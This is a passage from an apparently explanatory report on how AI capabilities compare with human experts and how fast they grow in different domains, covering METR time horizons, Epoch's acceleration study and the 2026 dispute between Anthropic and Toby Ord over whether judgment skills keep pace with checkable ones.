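| Agentic capabilities | Long computer tasks, software repair | About level with skilled generalists |
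| Older question-answering tests | Mostly saturated benchmarks | Unknown, since nobody has run them on leading models |

On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. The gap was larger on a chemistry test, where the scores were 80.9% and 43.3%. But the lab cautions that scores on these benchmarks depend more on broad recall across a field than on the ability to do research. A chemist who specializes in one area may know little about another, while models are trained on text about both. Models could therefore outscore experts on these tests just because their training data covers the field densely.

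On the science scale, every model since 2023 has scored above the human groups. On puzzles, models have been catching up with people. If recent progress continues in a straight line, they should reach the level of experts in spring 2027 and that of top performers by mid-2028. On agentic work, the lab expects models to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. If these forecasts are right, people would no longer lead on any of the scales within two years, but models could still be much further ahead on some scales than on others.

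Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and many different sets of abilities could explain them. To get a stable answer, the lab assumed that more expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every scale. It also assumed that a new release in a model family usually improves on the last, although the data could overrule this. The second assumption is a problem for studying trends because, where data are missing, the analysis will tend to show progress. For example, it will tend to place a new model above its predecessor on puzzles even if nobody has tested the new model on them.

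Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which explained the scores equally well but put leading models below the average adult on the puzzle scale. The finding that models are stronger at science questions than at puzzles, relative to experts, is much more reliable than any of the forecast dates.

### Rates of progress in different domains

Another way to compare skills is by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. It models the chance of success as:

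chance of success = σ(β × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length))

The slope β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, about the average on METR's main tests, a model has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon and a 23% chance of completing one four times as long. Its success rate reaches 80% only when tasks are about a fifth as long as its horizon.

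METR's original tests covered software and research. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the organization applied the method to published results in other subjects:

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and computer programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
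| Self-driving by Tesla cars | Measured differently | About 20 months |

AI improved at operating computers about as fast as in mathematics, but from a much lower level. If the horizons in both domains keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio between them will stay the same. For example, horizons of 100 minutes and 2 minutes become 800 and 16 after three doublings. The longer is still 50 times the shorter, but the difference has grown from 98 minutes to 784. Here too, whether the profile became more uneven depends on the measure. The gap can also be measured as a delay: at one doubling every four months, the shorter horizon would take almost two years to reach the longer one's current length, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

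Horizons diverge much more when they grow at different rates. If one doubles every 4 months and another every 20, then after 20 months the first has grown 32-fold and the second has doubled, so the ratio between them has grown 16-fold. The self-driving figures show that progress can be this much slower in some domains. However, Tesla's system is not a language model, so its slow progress is weak evidence of how training affects a language model's other skills.

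Checkability doesn't explain the lag in computer use well, since a program can often tell whether an agent has changed a setting or filled in a form. One benchmark's creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests a problem with vision or the tools. METR doubts that this explains the low scores on the other benchmark, where agents can read a page's underlying structure as text.

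METR's domains leave out most kinds of work. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks don't cover. Almost every benchmark task is also inexpensive to run and score, so developers can easily use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. The similar doubling times therefore show that progress is broad among checkable skills, but not whether it extends to other skills.

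Time also isn't a good measure of difficulty for every kind of task. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A horizon calculated from this small decline would exceed 1,000 minutes, but it would be a poor measure of how well the model understands video.

Growth rates are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's software results, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks appear shorter than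 they should, but this possible bias remains untested.

### Faster progress since reasoning models

Software progress has since sped up. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

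Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether reasoning models explain such changes. The researchers fitted several kinds of curve to older results, then checked which best predicted later results. They did this for Epoch's general index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The first three had all accelerated. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for others, predicted them best. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch warns that developers also began using more computing power per answer around the same time, so the label "reasoning" covers several changes.

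Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, even though a program can score it automatically. A single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's conditions differ from those of recent reinforcement learning, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. If so, WeirdML is another case where automatic scoring helps little without training on similar tasks. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

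According to *WeirdML time horizons*, models' time horizons on these tasks rose steadily from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months. These estimates are uncertain because language models estimated how long the tasks would take people.

Epoch's study supports the claim that AI progress on checkable skills sped up, since its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. If other skills kept improving at their old pace, AI skill profiles would have become more jagged after 2024, but the study has no comparable data over time for skills such as writing or legal judgment.

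### Tasks that require judgment

METR's newer tests include some of these less checkable skills. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives both results in its summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. But Kinniment and colleagues found that on most of the coding and optimization tasks, models matched or beat the skilled people they tested.

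METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent's behavior.

These results show that judgment lags behind, but not how fast it is changing. The count of useful evaluations can stay at zero while the designs get better, until one is good enough to be useful. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so low skill does not imply a lack of progress.

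Progress at everyday work is also hard to judge from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

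How slow the growth looks depends on the success rate chosen. The completion rates that OpenAI reported for its agents in March and October, given earlier, allow a rough estimate. It treats the two groups of assignments as tasks of 3 and 6 hours and fits METR's curve to them:

| Success rate | Horizon, March 2026 | Horizon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

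The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The second row is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the figures. If the mix of assignments stayed similar, agents' ability to do longer tasks improved faster than their reliability on short ones.

Missing background knowledge probably explains part of the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on internal work, as it may have in Epoch's tests of its own work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its time horizons are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in the time than to what an experienced employee could do. An eight-hour benchmark task may therefore take someone who knows the project much less time.

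### The dispute between Anthropic and Toby Ord

In June 2026, Anthropic and Toby Ord disagreed about how less checkable skills improve. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that every capability the company could measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Ord replied that less checkable skills gain less and may level off lower. He had already argued that reinforcement learning gives depth without much breadth.

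In one Anthropic test of a checkable skill, Claude tries to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding work rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

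These results show that progress extends to tasks without an exact score. But "open-ended" here means that the user hasn't specified the solution, and the result can still be checkable. In Anthropic's example, tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and Claude found the setting responsible. The engineer could confirm the fix by seeing whether the jobs ran. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and the success rate could also have changed because employees assigned different tasks.

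Choosing the next step in a research project is a better test of judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, Opus 4.6 55%, Opus 4.7 59% and Mythos Preview 64%.

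The steady rise supports Anthropic's claim that judgment is improving. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. To check that the judge didn't automatically favor models, Anthropic ran a second test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which also shows how much harder it is to improve on a strong choice.

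The number of moments is also small. With 129 comparisons, a result of 64% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Four rising scores in a row are better evidence of progress than any single score, but they can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The figures also don't show that the skills follow a common curve. A speedup can grow without limit, whereas a win rate can't exceed 100%. Between the first and last models tested, the speedup grew about 17-fold and the win rate rose by 13 points. Lewis's objection applies here because there is no common scale for judging which improvement is larger. At most, Anthropic's evidence shows that all these skills have improved and none has visibly stopped improving.

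That is compatible with what Ord expects. Skills heading for very different limits can look nearly identical at first. Suppose two skills start at 5 points and follow S-shaped curves with the same initial rate of growth, but one levels off at 100 and the other at 60:

| Periods of training | Skill that levels off at 100 | Skill that levels off at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 |
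| 4 | 46 | 36 |
| 6 | 77 | 51 |

After two periods, measurement error could easily hide the difference between the curves, so a researcher would need results from much later periods to tell them apart.

Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, and that it is unclear whether current training methods can close them. Favaro and Clark consider it possible that more data and computing power can't produce good research judgment, although they think a general stall is unlikely. Their best argument against a permanent limit is that models once failed at other qualitative skills, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and later became good at them.

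The company also had a commercial interest in a story of rapid progress. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the week before, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). This is a reason to want outside measurements, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

METR's November results support the first part of Ord's reply, since models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment than on coding. They don't test the second part, that judgment levels off lower. To test that, researchers would have to give the same judgment tasks to several more generations of models and compare each generation with skilled people who had the same background information. Human experts should grade the results without knowing whether a model or a person produced them.

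Anthropic could improve its next-step test by reporting how each model does at moments when the researcher chose well, where the current win rate of about 20% leaves plenty of room to improve. It could also test more moments. It would need about 1,000 to bring the margin of error down to 3 percentage points, and small differences between successive models would still be uncertain.

The comparison also requires information about how models were trained, because public test scores alone can't show why their judgment improved. If models improve at judgment only after developers start rewarding it, for example with rubrics, then progress depends on building better judges and could slow where they are unavailable. If judgment improves as much in models trained only on checkable tasks, the skill must be carrying over from those tasks.

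Companies hold some of the relevant data, but outsiders can rarely examine it. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the dispute.
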